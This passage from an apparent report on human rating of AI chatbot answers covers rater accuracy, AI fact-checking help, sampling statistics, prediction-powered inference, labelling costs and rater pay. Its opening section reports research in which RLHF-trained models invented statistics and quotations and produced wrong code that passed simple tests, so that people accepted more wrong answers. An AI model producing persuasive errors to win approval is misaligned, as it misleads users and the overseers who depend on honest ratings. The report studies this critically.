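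| Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more often correct than before, but people approved more of them because the wrong ones had become more convincing. The readers in the first column ended up doing worse than chance, since random guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time. They were still making an effort, using the full three minutes both before and after. The programming students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

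In the reading task, the model had learned to invent statistics and quotations that looked relevant, and to argue consistently for one answer where it had previously switched between the two. After RLHF, its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own simple tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. The students also found fewer errors with their usual shortcut of looking for code likely to fail in unusual cases. All of this could happen without any intention to deceive, as long as persuasive mistakes scored well in training.

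The programming result needs a qualification. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which they had found to be a fair approximation of how the students checked code. The reading results, by contrast, come from actual human judgements. The people whose judgements produced the first column had no time limit, so haste among the raters who supply training data can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less.

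The language models had about seven billion parameters and are now very old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Wen and colleagues also did not vary how much time or skill the checkers had. But the cause they identified does not depend on a model's size. As long as the reward depends on what people approve, training can lead a model to make mistakes that people fail to notice.

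### Practice, time and help from AI

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested people on work much closer to an ordinary rater's. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users, got reference labels from highly skilled raters, and had 475 people from the crowd-work site Prolific check the sentences online. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time.

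Raters can judge 75% of sentences correctly without catching three-quarters of the errors. If 75 of every 100 sentences were true, a rater who marked every sentence as accurate would be right 75% of the time and catch no errors. To find out how well raters notice mistakes, a developer has to look separately at the false sentences.

The researchers then gave raters help from an AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw only the search results and quotations. No other kind of help made a reliable difference.

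Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than people with no help, because they tended to follow it. The quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. Raters who see only quotations have to read them and reach their own verdict. A company that wants a second opinion from its raters should therefore show them the evidence and hide the verdict.

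In a later round, with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy rose to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues attributed the improvement to practice. Practice probably helped, but weaker raters may also have dropped out, and raters were working more slowly. They checked an average of 13 sentences an hour in the later experiments, some of which included AI help, compared with 25 in the first round. The experiment didn't vary raters' time limits, so it can't separate the effect of practice from that of having more time.

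Raters can also pick the better answer partly because it is longer, and a model trained on such choices may learn to produce length before quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared pairs of texts that the researchers had deliberately made better or worse. They identified the better text more reliably by choosing between the two than by scoring each against an expert's checklist. The researchers then rewrote the worse texts in 300 pairs to reverse which text was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance was associated with length. If annotators had chosen the better text 80% of the time, for example, about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance would be associated with length.

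### Questions outside a rater's expertise

Until December 2024, people rating Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic could skip a question if they lacked essential expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the example of a doctor, who could skip a question about law. TechCrunch then reported that new internal guidance had withdrawn this option. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes both versions. Under the new version, raters had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the knowledge. Some raters objected in internal chats.

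Google replied to TechCrunch that raters judge the content of answers and also give useful feedback on style, format and other factors. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. Google had long described its search ratings in much the same way, although it also used them to train ranking models. It did not rule out a similar use of the Gemini ratings in its reply.

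Google's point about style is reasonable. Someone who knows no chemistry can tell whether an explanation of a reaction is clear and answers the question, but their judgement of its accuracy is little better than a guess. Suppose raters are right about 90% of the answers they understand and 50% of those they don't. If a fifth of their work falls outside their knowledge, their overall accuracy drops only to 82%, which may look acceptable. But the extra mistakes are all on specialist questions, where users are also least likely to notice an error.

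If every rater skips a hard question, however, it gets no rating. Google could have let raters judge the style, leave the accuracy blank and pass the question on to a specialist. The required note would serve a similar purpose if Google's staff used it to set aside doubtful verdicts on accuracy, but Google did not say whether they did. Jain and colleagues gave raters the option "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer. That makes sense when measuring raters' accuracy, but in everyday work raters would learn to guess.

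### Raters who use AI themselves

A rater who doesn't know the answer can also ask a chatbot. The 2023 Swiss study estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI. That figure is weak evidence for The Next Web's inference that the gap between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines has closed, because workers who earn a few cents per task have a reason to use AI whether or not it does the task well.

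Better-paid raters also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that contractors had lost their jobs for it. He spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, two of them through the recruitment firm Mercor, and obtained internal documents. Such projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to one of the documents. One person said "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using AI because they "just needed a little boost", and shared what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Neither Mercor nor the documents give a number, so the report doesn't show how common the practice is.

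Other contractors have to judge whether a rater has used AI. These reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid them to use AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable, or to tell a rater what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. They also may not use the grammar checker Grammarly for their own comments. This system will miss raters who use AI carefully and may punish those who just write tidily. Accused raters can hardly defend themselves if they never hear the evidence.

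It is unclear whether AI use makes ratings less accurate. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built correctly judged 87.7% of all the sentences, well above the average for people on Prolific. But they had trained it for the task, and it combined 50 attempts for each verdict, whereas a hurried rater may ask whichever chatbot is open just once. The developer of the model under review also believes that the rating is an independent human opinion. If the rater's chatbot makes the same mistake as the model, it will mark the answer as correct, and the developer will have a record that a person checked it.

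Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and who sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. This person doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too. If a share s of raters choose at random and the rest prefer the better answer with probability p, then

share of votes for the better answer = (1 − s) × p + s × 0.5

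If honest raters choose the better answer 70% of the time and one rater in ten chooses at random, the better answer still gets 68% of the votes. If that tenth always did the opposite of what an honest rater would do, the better answer would get 66%. A few saboteurs working independently therefore change little. Raters who rely on the same chatbot are more dangerous because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 40% of raters follow a chatbot that picks the wrong answer, and 60% of the others choose the right one. The right answer then gets only 36% of the votes, and the developer trains its model on the wrong one.

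## How the labour and its cost grow with use

A chatbot that answers twice as many questions does not always need twice as many raters. If the developer only wants to know how often the chatbot is wrong, a few thousand labels are enough at almost any level of traffic. If a person has to check every answer, the work doubles when the traffic doubles. The work of finding particular errors depends mainly on how rare they are.

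### Measuring one error rate

Suppose staff draw n answers at random and raters find that a share p of them fail the standard. A second sample would give a slightly different share, purely by chance. The typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of samples, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. If z stands for 1.96 and d for the margin of error the developer will accept, then

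d = z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of labels:

n = z²p(1 − p)/d²

A developer who expects an error rate of about 2% and wants to estimate it to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, needs 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 3,012 labels. At five minutes per label, that is 251 hours of work, or about 31 eight-hour shifts.

The formula does not include traffic, so a service that gives a million answers a day needs the same 3,012 labels as one that gives a billion. Precision depends on how many answers the raters judge, not on what fraction of all answers that is. Only a very small service could manage with fewer, since 3,012 answers might be most of what it produced.

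Halving the margin of error to a quarter of a point quadruples the number of labels needed, to about 12,000. The error rate also gets harder to measure as the chatbot improves. A margin of half a point is useful when the error rate is 2%, but at 0.5% the same margin would give a range of zero to 1%. To keep the margin at a quarter of the error rate, as in the first example, the developer would need about 12,200 labels.

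The formula accounts only for random sampling error. If raters miss half the errors, a true rate of 2% will look like 1%, and collecting more labels will not correct it. Having three raters judge each answer may reduce their mistakes, but it increases the work from 3,012 labels to about 9,000 judgements.

Two samples of this size are also too small to confirm a modest improvement. Suppose the old version errs on 2% of answers and the new one on 1.5%. Because chance affects both estimates, the margin of error on their difference is about 0.66 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.5-point difference itself. Even with 5,300 labels per version, the developer would miss the improvement about half the time. The developer would need about 10,800 labels per version to detect it four times out of five.

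Comparing two versions usually takes fewer labels if both answer the same questions, as in Google's side-by-side experiments. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured this effect on six collections of machine translations that people had scored. If the systems had translated different texts, the variance of the estimated difference between them would have been 16% to 181% higher, depending on the collection. The number of labels needed rises in proportion to the variance, so a developer who used separate texts would have needed nearly three times as many labels in the collection with the largest increase.

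### Slices, drift and new releases

A developer that also wants to know the error rate in each slice needs far more labels. Fifty languages and twenty subjects make 1,000 slices. Measuring each as precisely as in the first example takes about 3 million labels, or 251,000 hours. If a full-time rater works 220 shifts a year, that is a year's work for about 143 people.

A developer can save labour by accepting a wider margin of error for each slice. A margin of two percentage points takes only about 190 labels per slice, or 190,000 in all. But with an expected error rate of 2%, a sample that small could hardly distinguish a slice with almost no errors from one with twice the average rate. It would still reveal a serious problem, such as a language in which 15% of answers are wrong, and that may be all the developer needs from most slices.

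Traffic therefore affects the cost of measurement indirectly. A growing service usually attracts new kinds of user, who bring languages and uses that the developer hasn't measured. More questions in the same languages and on the same subjects don't add to the cost.

Measurements also go out of date when facts change, as the ferry fare did. A new release causes a bigger problem, because the old labels describe answers that the new model may never give. If a developer released six updates a year and remeasured all 1,000 slices after each one, raters would have to produce 18 million labels a year. The developer could remeasure only the slices that the update was likely to affect, but retraining can also cause errors in unrelated answers, so the developer would still need a smaller sample from the rest.

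Repeating a measurement is particularly difficult when the raters are specialists. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with expert judgement on decisions that European executives face, describes this as a limitation. A new group of evaluators would produce different numbers, which researchers would have to check statistically against the old ones, and the organisation loses access to the original experts. Adding newer models to the comparison therefore becomes steadily less practical unless the researchers repeat the whole study. If the same specialists are still available, a developer can reduce this problem by having them judge some of the old model's answers again alongside the new ones.

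### Checking every answer

For illustration, suppose a service gives a billion answers a day and a person takes five minutes to check each one. The work would take about 83 million hours a day, or 10.4 million eight-hour shifts. The developer would need about 14.6 million full-time raters, each working five days a week.

A billion answers a day is a realistic size for the largest services. OpenAI's September *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. If each asked six questions a week, they would receive slightly more than a billion answers a day. If Google's roughly 16,000 search raters all worked full shifts on such answers, they could check about 1.5 million a day, or 0.15% of the total.

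Checking only sensitive subjects reduces the number of shifts needed, but that number still doubles when traffic doubles. If 5% of the questions are medical, checking only those would take about 520,000 shifts a day. The number of flags also grows in proportion to traffic. In the earlier example, a million answers produced 1,180 flags, so a billion would produce 1.18 million, and reviewing them all would take more than 12,000 shifts a day.

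| Task | Answers to judge at 100 million a day | Answers to judge at 1 billion a day |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the overall error rate once | 3,012 | 3,012 |
| Measure 1,000 slices once | About 3 million | About 3 million |
| Review every flag | 118,000 a day | 1.18 million a day |
| Check every answer | 100 million a day | 1 billion a day |

A developer can afford to measure how well a very large service performs, but it can't have people check everything the service produces. It can review a sample of the flags, as the reviewers in the ferry case did. The work then stays constant as use grows, but reviewers read complaints from a smaller share of users.

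### Rare errors cost more to find

Measuring an error rate does not give the developer many examples to learn from. To understand why a chatbot makes a certain kind of mistake, or to build a test for it, staff may want 100 real cases. The average number of answers they have to review is

reviews = errors wanted / (error rate × share of errors that raters notice)

If raters notice every error, finding 100 errors takes about 2,000 reviews at an error rate of 5% and 20,000 at 0.5%. At five minutes per review, the work needed to find one error rises from 100 minutes to nearly 17 hours. If raters notice only half the errors, these figures double.

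False alarms also become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. Suppose raters wrongly reject 1% of correct answers. At the 5% error rate, they would reject 19 correct answers for every 100 errors they found. At 0.5%, they would reject about 199, so two-thirds of the reported errors would be false and someone would have to recheck the reports.

Staff can reduce the work by looking where errors are more likely. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, studied programs that decide whether a news article is positive, neutral or negative towards a person or organisation. The programs attach a probability to each decision, so the researchers could pick out the 10% of decisions that were least confident. In four collections of articles, the error rate in this group was 2.1 to 4.4 times the overall rate. In one collection of Slovenian news, 7.6% of all decisions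 were wrong, compared with 33.6% of the least confident. A reviewer looking for 100 errors there would need to check about 300 decisions instead of 1,300.

The least confident tenth of decisions contained about 44% of the errors in that collection and only 21% in another, so a reviewer who checked only that tenth would miss the rest. A developer also cannot use such a selection to measure the overall error rate unless it corrects for how it chose the answers. A chatbot's answer usually contains several claims, so staff would first need a way to turn the model's uncertainty into a single ranking of answers.

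Other programs were poor at correcting the doubtful decisions once they had been found. In the collection where the method worked worst, 90 of the 216 least confident decisions were wrong. A second classifier corrected 24 of them but made 59 correct decisions wrong. A language model corrected 11 and made 9 wrong. The best result Chatterjee and colleagues obtained on this group was about a tenth of the improvement that perfect correction would have brought. Targeting therefore reduces the number of answers people have to read to find an error, but they may still have to correct it themselves.

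### Combining human and machine labels

A model judge can label a million answers in the time a person takes to label a few. Its labels may be systematically wrong, however, and averaging more of them does not remove the bias. Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a small number of human ones, which it uses to estimate and remove the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many predictions but few measurements. They note that survey statisticians had long used closely related methods.

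Suppose a model judge marks 2.6% of a million answers as wrong. The developer draws 2,000 other answers at random from the same traffic and has both the judge and human raters label them. The judge marks 50 as wrong (2.5%), and the raters mark 40 (2%). The judge therefore overstates the error rate by about half a point, and the corrected estimate for the million answers is 2.1%. In general,

estimate = judge's error rate on the large sample − (judge's rate − raters' rate on the small sample)

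The margin of error depends on how much the two sets of labels differ:

d = z × √(variance of the difference / n + variance of the judge's labels / N)

Here n is the number of answers that people label, and N is the number that only the judge labels. When N is very large, the second term is close to zero, which leaves the ordinary formula for a margin of error, but with the variance of the difference between human and machine labels in place of the variance of the human labels.

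Suppose the true error rate is again 2% and the judge and the raters disagree on 0.5% of answers, half in each direction, so there is no net bias. The difference between the labels is +1 or −1 on 0.5% of answers and zero on the rest, so its variance is 0.005. The developer now needs 1.96² × 0.005 / 0.005², or about 768 human labels, instead of 3,012.

The plain method can do worse than using human labels alone if the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) avoids most of this risk by weighting the machine labels according to the judge's quality, from nearly full weight for a good judge to none for a useless one. The table shows how many human labels a developer would need with and without this weighting, assuming unlimited machine labels and no net bias.

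| Answers on which judge and raters disagree | Human labels, full weight on the judge | Human labels, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 768 | 719 |
| 1% | 1,537 | 1,341 |
| 2% | 3,073 | 2,289 |

A judge that agrees with people on 98% of answers saves no human labels if its own labels are used at full weight. When errors are this rare, agreement is a poor guide to how much human work a judge can save, just as overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many errors a rater catches. A better guide is the squared correlation between human and machine labels, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). With plentiful machine labels and the best weight, it equals the share of human labels saved. It is 0.76 in the first row of the table and 0.24 in the last.

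Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives the same limit in a form that a developer can use to plan a study. If n* is the number of human labels a study would need without a judge, and ρ² is the squared correlation, then no quantity of machine labels can bring the human ones below

n* × (1 − ρ²)

In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.7 and a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge. With 2,000 machine ratings, it needs 65 human ones, close to the floor of 60. When the judge is weak, extra machine ratings save few human ones. If ρ² is 0.1 and a study would need 100 human ratings without a judge, doubling the machine ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92.

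Kim also recommends directing human ratings to the slices where the judge is least reliable. The example has two equal slices, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. The cheapest plan uses 94 human ratings, 33 in the slice the judge handles well and 61 in the other. A badly chosen plan needs 195 for the same precision. The benefit over spreading the ratings evenly is modest, reaching 12.9% when the judge was very good in one slice and nearly useless in the other, and barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

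The most useful judges are more accurate than the model they grade, but a developer may have none that is clearly better than its newest model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels. In their experiments, the savings were "even more modest" than this theoretical limit. In the last row of the table, judge and chatbot are each wrong on 2% of answers, and the saving is only about a quarter. The saving is larger in the first row because the judge there makes a quarter as many mistakes as the chatbot.

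The correction is still worth making, because relying on the judge alone can give badly wrong results. Gao and colleagues repeatedly sampled their translation data and calculated 95% intervals for the difference in quality between two systems. Intervals based only on one model judge's scores were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. Adding a small number of human scores raised that to about 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human scores alone.

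### When the saving disappears

A sample of 768 labels may be too small. If the judge and the raters disagree on 0.5% of answers, the sample will contain only about four disagreements on average, and roughly one time in ten it will contain one or none. The developer would then calculate a margin of error at most about half as wide as it should be, and couldn't tell that it was wrong. With 3,012 human labels and no judge, the sample would contain about 60 errors. Gao and colleagues found in simulations that, with few human labels, the standard test can falsely detect a difference more often than it should. They offer an alternative that avoids this problem but makes other assumptions about the data. For rare errors, a developer would be wise to collect considerably more human labels than the formula requires.

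The basic method also assumes that the answers labelled by raters and by the judge come from the same traffic. If raters label answers from March and the judge labels answers from June, after a new release, the correction is based on the wrong errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of change in the data, but the developer has to know how the traffic has changed.

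Reusing data causes another problem. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested several versions of the method on house prices. When they used the same data to train the prediction model and to correct it, the intervals were so narrow that they missed the true value too often. A developer who adjusts a judge's instructions until it agrees with 500 human labels therefore needs new human labels to estimate the judge's bias.

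Missing human labels are hardest to correct for when they are not missing by chance. If raters skip the questions they find difficult, the remaining labels cover the easier questions, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues found that every method they tested gave biased results in this case, including the one that used only human labels. Staff therefore have to choose which answers people will label and make sure that someone labels them.

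Even with a proper sample, the method treats the human labels as correct. If raters and the judge both accept a persuasive false answer, there is no disagreement for the method to correct, so the error remains.

### Faster corrections, up to a point

People can also work faster if a program prepares a draft for them to correct. Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, measured this on 160 household inventories from Marseille, written in Latin mixed with Occitan between 1258 and 1446. The goal was to build a parser, a program that labels the grammar of each word and links it to the words it depends on. Existing Latin parsers handled the inventories badly, so Pizzorno, an expert in the language, used one to produce a first draft and then corrected it.

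The work took nine rounds of about 200 sentences each. In each round, the current parser labelled the sentences, Pizzorno corrected them, and a new parser was trained on all the corrections so far. After 1,804 sentences and 33 hours, the parser linked 92% of words correctly and with the right kind of link, up from 48%.

| Round | Minutes per sentence | Words whose links the expert corrected |
|---|---|---|
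| 1 | 2.57 | 54.3% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 31.5% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 23.2% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 22.2% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 14.1% |
| 6 | 0.78 | 17.8% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 15.6% |
| 8 | 0.65 | 17.8% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 18.0% |

Time per sentence fell by four-fifths, but from the fifth round on, the share of corrected words stayed between 14% and 18%. Pizzorno attributes this plateau to the texts, in which a phrase can often be analysed in more than one way. A second expert might reasonably have judged about a third of the final parser's remaining errors differently, and clearer guidelines would help more with those than further rounds would. Rare words were also an obstacle, because learning that *sendar* is a silk fabric helps with no other word. Of 69 word forms to which the first parser assigned the wrong dictionary entry, 51 were still wrong after the last round.

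The later gains in speed need another explanation, because the time per sentence fell by 41% between the fifth and ninth rounds even though the share of corrections rose slightly. Practice is the most likely cause, but a person who has come to trust a program may also read its drafts less carefully. The study doesn't show how much each contributed, because one person, Pizzorno, did all the correcting and also prepared the test sentences. Pizzorno analysed repeated phrases almost identically in different rounds, which is some evidence against growing carelessness.

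The inventories were also unusually repetitive. Nearly nine sentences in ten begin with the word *item*, and most list objects. Questions to a chatbot vary far more, so drafts would probably save less time. Even with the same fivefold gain, checking a billion answers a day would still take about 2 million shifts a day, and a fivefold increase in traffic would bring that back to 10.4 million. Drafts reduce the time spent on each answer, but someone still has to read every answer to find the ones that need correcting.

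### What a usable label costs

The price a developer pays for a label is not the full cost if it has to throw some labels away. The relation is simple:

cost per usable label = price per label / share of labels kept

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared language models with people at deciding whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, nobody in particular, or one specific person. Forty-one people from Prolific, who had described themselves as skilled in English language, each labelled 48 comments in about an hour. Their labels cost $40.98 per 100, but the analysis used labels from only 18 of them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Labels from local students who had done well in linguistics classes cost $68.75 per 100.

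Hartmann concludes that the students were cheaper per usable label, but the students' $68.75 is the cost before discarding anyone, while the crowdworkers' cost is calculated after discarding people. The analysis first removed people who did worse than chance on comments that required them to look up the surrounding discussion. It then kept only the more accurate half of those who remained, so it discarded some people for below-average accuracy rather than carelessness. The same selection kept only two of the seven students, which would raise their cost to about $241 per 100 usable labels.

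Comparing the cost of correct labels gives another ranking, in which the crowdworkers look cheaper. They were right 68.5% of the time and the students 80.8%, so 100 correct labels cost $59.82 from the crowdworkers and $85.13 from the students. But a developer buying labels for new answers doesn't know which ones are correct. It would have to identify weak raters with test questions or by comparing raters with one another, and both methods cost money. With only seven students, the difference in accuracy could also be due to chance.

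The study shows that finished data can cost more than twice the invoiced price, depending on how strict the buyer is. The next table applies the study's prices to the tasks above. Those prices are for judgements that take little more than a minute, so a five-minute check at the same hourly pay would cost about four times as much.

| Task | Labels | At $40.98 per 100 | At $93.33 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
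| Measure one error rate | 3,012 | $1,200 | $2,800 |
| Find 100 errors at a 0.5% error rate | 20,000 | $8,200 | $18,700 |
| Measure 1,000 slices | 3 million | $1.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Check a billion answers | 1 billion | $410 million a day | $933 million a day |

At these prices, a single measurement costs a large developer almost nothing, and even measuring a thousand slices is affordable, but checking every answer would cost at least $150 billion a year.

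Specialists can raise the cost of labelling considerably even if they judge few answers. Suppose a doctor's label costs twenty times as much as a lay rater's, and the developer sends doctors only the 5% of answers that are medical. The average label then costs 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 times the lay price, and about half of the money goes to the doctors.

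## Pay and working conditions of raters

The price a developer pays for a label has to cover the vendor and any staffing firm as well as the rater. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, workers hired through staffing firms earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the firms took their cut.

The fullest account of raters' pay in the United States is a survey that AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran between April and July 2025. They interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents for about an hour each.

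### What US workers reported

The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 paid hours. Pay varied with the type of contract.

| Contract | Share of respondents | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Multiplying the overall median hourly wage by the overall median weekly hours and by 52 weeks gives $22,620 a year, the figure that AWU-CWA and TechEquity use. It is only a rough guide to a typical income, because people who earn the median wage may not work the median hours, and anyone without paid leave earns less. More than half of the respondents had at least one other job. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

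Independent contractors earned much more per hour than part-time employees, but US law does not give them a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries at work. They also did more unpaid work. Among contractors, 56% said their training was unpaid, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Across all contract types, 53% of workers were not paid for the tests they took to qualify for a job. One person who had worked on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, described passing such a test and then getting no work.

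Raters also lose money while they wait for tasks. About two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers with nothing to do, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them for this time. The effect on a rater's real wage is

effective hourly pay = hourly wage × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A rater who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another three hours unpaid effectively earns $13.59 an hour. With eight unpaid hours, the rater earns $11.76 an hour. Kirn Gill II, the search rater at Telus, earned $14 an hour in Missouri, where he said the minimum wage was $13.75, so even a short unpaid wait could bring his effective pay below the minimum. Of the 22 respondents who had worked out their effective pay, 73% believed it had been below the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are underpaid are more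 likely to work this out, so the percentage may not apply to the other respondents.

Many employers set an average estimated time for each task. This applied to 69% of the respondents, more than half of whom said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker had to check whether YouTube videos broke the rules. The estimate was five minutes per video, though a video could last three hours, and a rater who took ten minutes would still be paid for five. On one Outlier project, workers had two hours to get a chatbot to misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. This rule gives workers a reason to report failures that aren't real.

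Raters often don't know how their employers judge them. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. A former Outlier worker with business expertise had an answer marked down by someone without it. The worker said managers preferred not to deal with appeals and advised people to raise their average by producing more good work.

Nearly a third of the respondents (31%) had been suspended, usually without pay. One Outlier worker was notified of a community guidelines violation, wrote to the support address and got what looked like an automatic reply. Three months later, a friendly manager had the account restored. The worker concluded that software had flagged it for no good reason, but Outlier gave no explanation that would confirm or refute this. Mechanical Turk worker Krista Pawloski said that platforms withhold their reasons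 to avoid helping scammers, but objected that honest workers should not lose their livelihoods without being told why.

### How far the figures can be trusted

AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so the percentages describe the people who answered rather than all US raters. Raters who are angry about pay have more reason to fill in a union's questionnaire than contented ones, and fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement may have kept others away. The union also has an interest in the results because it hopes to organise these workers, although that does not make the answers false.

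Some figures in the summary don't match the detailed results. According to the summary, employers regularly give 87% of respondents tasks they are not adequately trained for. In the detailed results, 20% said this happened several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month, a total of 83%, while 13% said it never happened. The 87% therefore seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". If "regularly" means at least weekly, the figure is 46%, which is still high.

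The share of independent contractors appears as 23% in one place and 19% in another. The share of workers who worried about meeting their financial responsibilities appears as 86%, but it should be 89% if the figures for "often" and "sometimes", which it combines, are correct. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall picture. Small sample sizes are a bigger problem, since the contractors' median wage is based on only 21 people.

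In the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, raters reported from their own survey that generalists who had never been promoted earned between $16.00 and $19.57 an hour, and that "super raters", most of whom have a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 to $30. Fraizer gives the same starting rates. These wages are above the national survey's median of $15, while the $12 to $14 that Gill says Telus pays is below it. The median is therefore plausible for a sample in which Telus and GlobalLogic were the two largest employers, although nearly all of this evidence comes from workers who want better pay.

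The letter also complains that different staffing firms pay mostly the same wages, and suggests that they may be coordinating illegally. Similar wages are weak evidence of that, because competition for GlobalLogic's business could equally push every firm towards the lowest wage that still attracts raters.

### Pay in Kenya, in the United States and for specialists

In 2023 Time magazine found that OpenAI had paid contractors in Kenya less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content, as Fraizer recounts. The American median is more than seven times as high. Lower prices in Kenya make up for only part of that gap. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that US raters face conditions similar to those in poorer countries, which is fair regarding insecurity and exposure to disturbing material, but not pay. Their survey covered only workers in the United States, so the comparison relies on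 other people's research.

Specialists are at the high end of the pay scale. Breaking Even, a newsletter about online work, gives rates of $45 to $250 an hour for experts in law, medicine and science. It may earn commission when readers sign up with the companies it covers, so it has a reason to make the work look attractive. Advertised rates also don't show how many hours of work specialists get. The newsletter describes generalist work as moving to cheaper countries or to machines, and notes that the delivery company DoorDash opened an AI training programme to its 8 million couriers in March 2026. If many join, generalists will have more competition for the remaining tasks.

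A qualification does not guarantee specialist pay. One rater with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had recruited experts in biology but that, with one exception, they did the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. Not everyone at Mercor, the firm best known for recruiting experts, is a specialist. Its Musen project for Meta employed about 5,000 people at its peak, at a base rate of $21 an hour. Futurism reported that when Mercor ended the project, it offered workers a very similar one called Nova at $16 an hour. Mercor promised steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours, but a worker would need 31% more hours at the new rate to earn the same amount.

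Contractors had expected Musen to run until at least the end of the year. One who moved to Nova said the tasks were nearly identical. Mercor's head of communications called the claims "inaccurate", according to VnExpress's *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*.

| Workers | Reported hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan contractors labelling violent content for OpenAI | Under $2 | Time, cited by Fraizer |
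| Telus raters in the US | $12 to $14 | Kirn Gill II, in AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| GlobalLogic generalists without a promotion | $16.00 to $19.57 | Alphabet Workers Union |
| GlobalLogic super raters | $20 to $30 | Alphabet Workers Union |
| Mercor contractors on Musen, then Nova | $21, then $16 | Futurism |
| Experts in law, medicine and science | $45 to $250 | Breaking Even |

Higher pay brings little security. Mercor could end a project with thousands of contractors at short notice, and the median respondent in the American survey had been with their employer for only a year. In Kenya, the workers who had labelled content for OpenAI also rated content for Meta, and they lost their jobs when they tried to organise.

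Some US contractors have sued over their employment status. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a class action claiming that it had treated employees as independent contractors, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The settlement did not decide whether the claim was right, so the status of raters on other platforms remains open.

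Confidentiality mostly protects the client. Many raters sign agreements that forbid them to describe their work, and one at Digitive, the staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, said this made it harder to write a convincing CV. Raters may also not know what their work is for. One worker who had labelled satellite images wondered how the client would use them. The companies, however, hold a lot of information about the raters. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reported that contractors brought at least seven class actions against Mercor within weeks of a data breach at another firm.

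### Disturbing material

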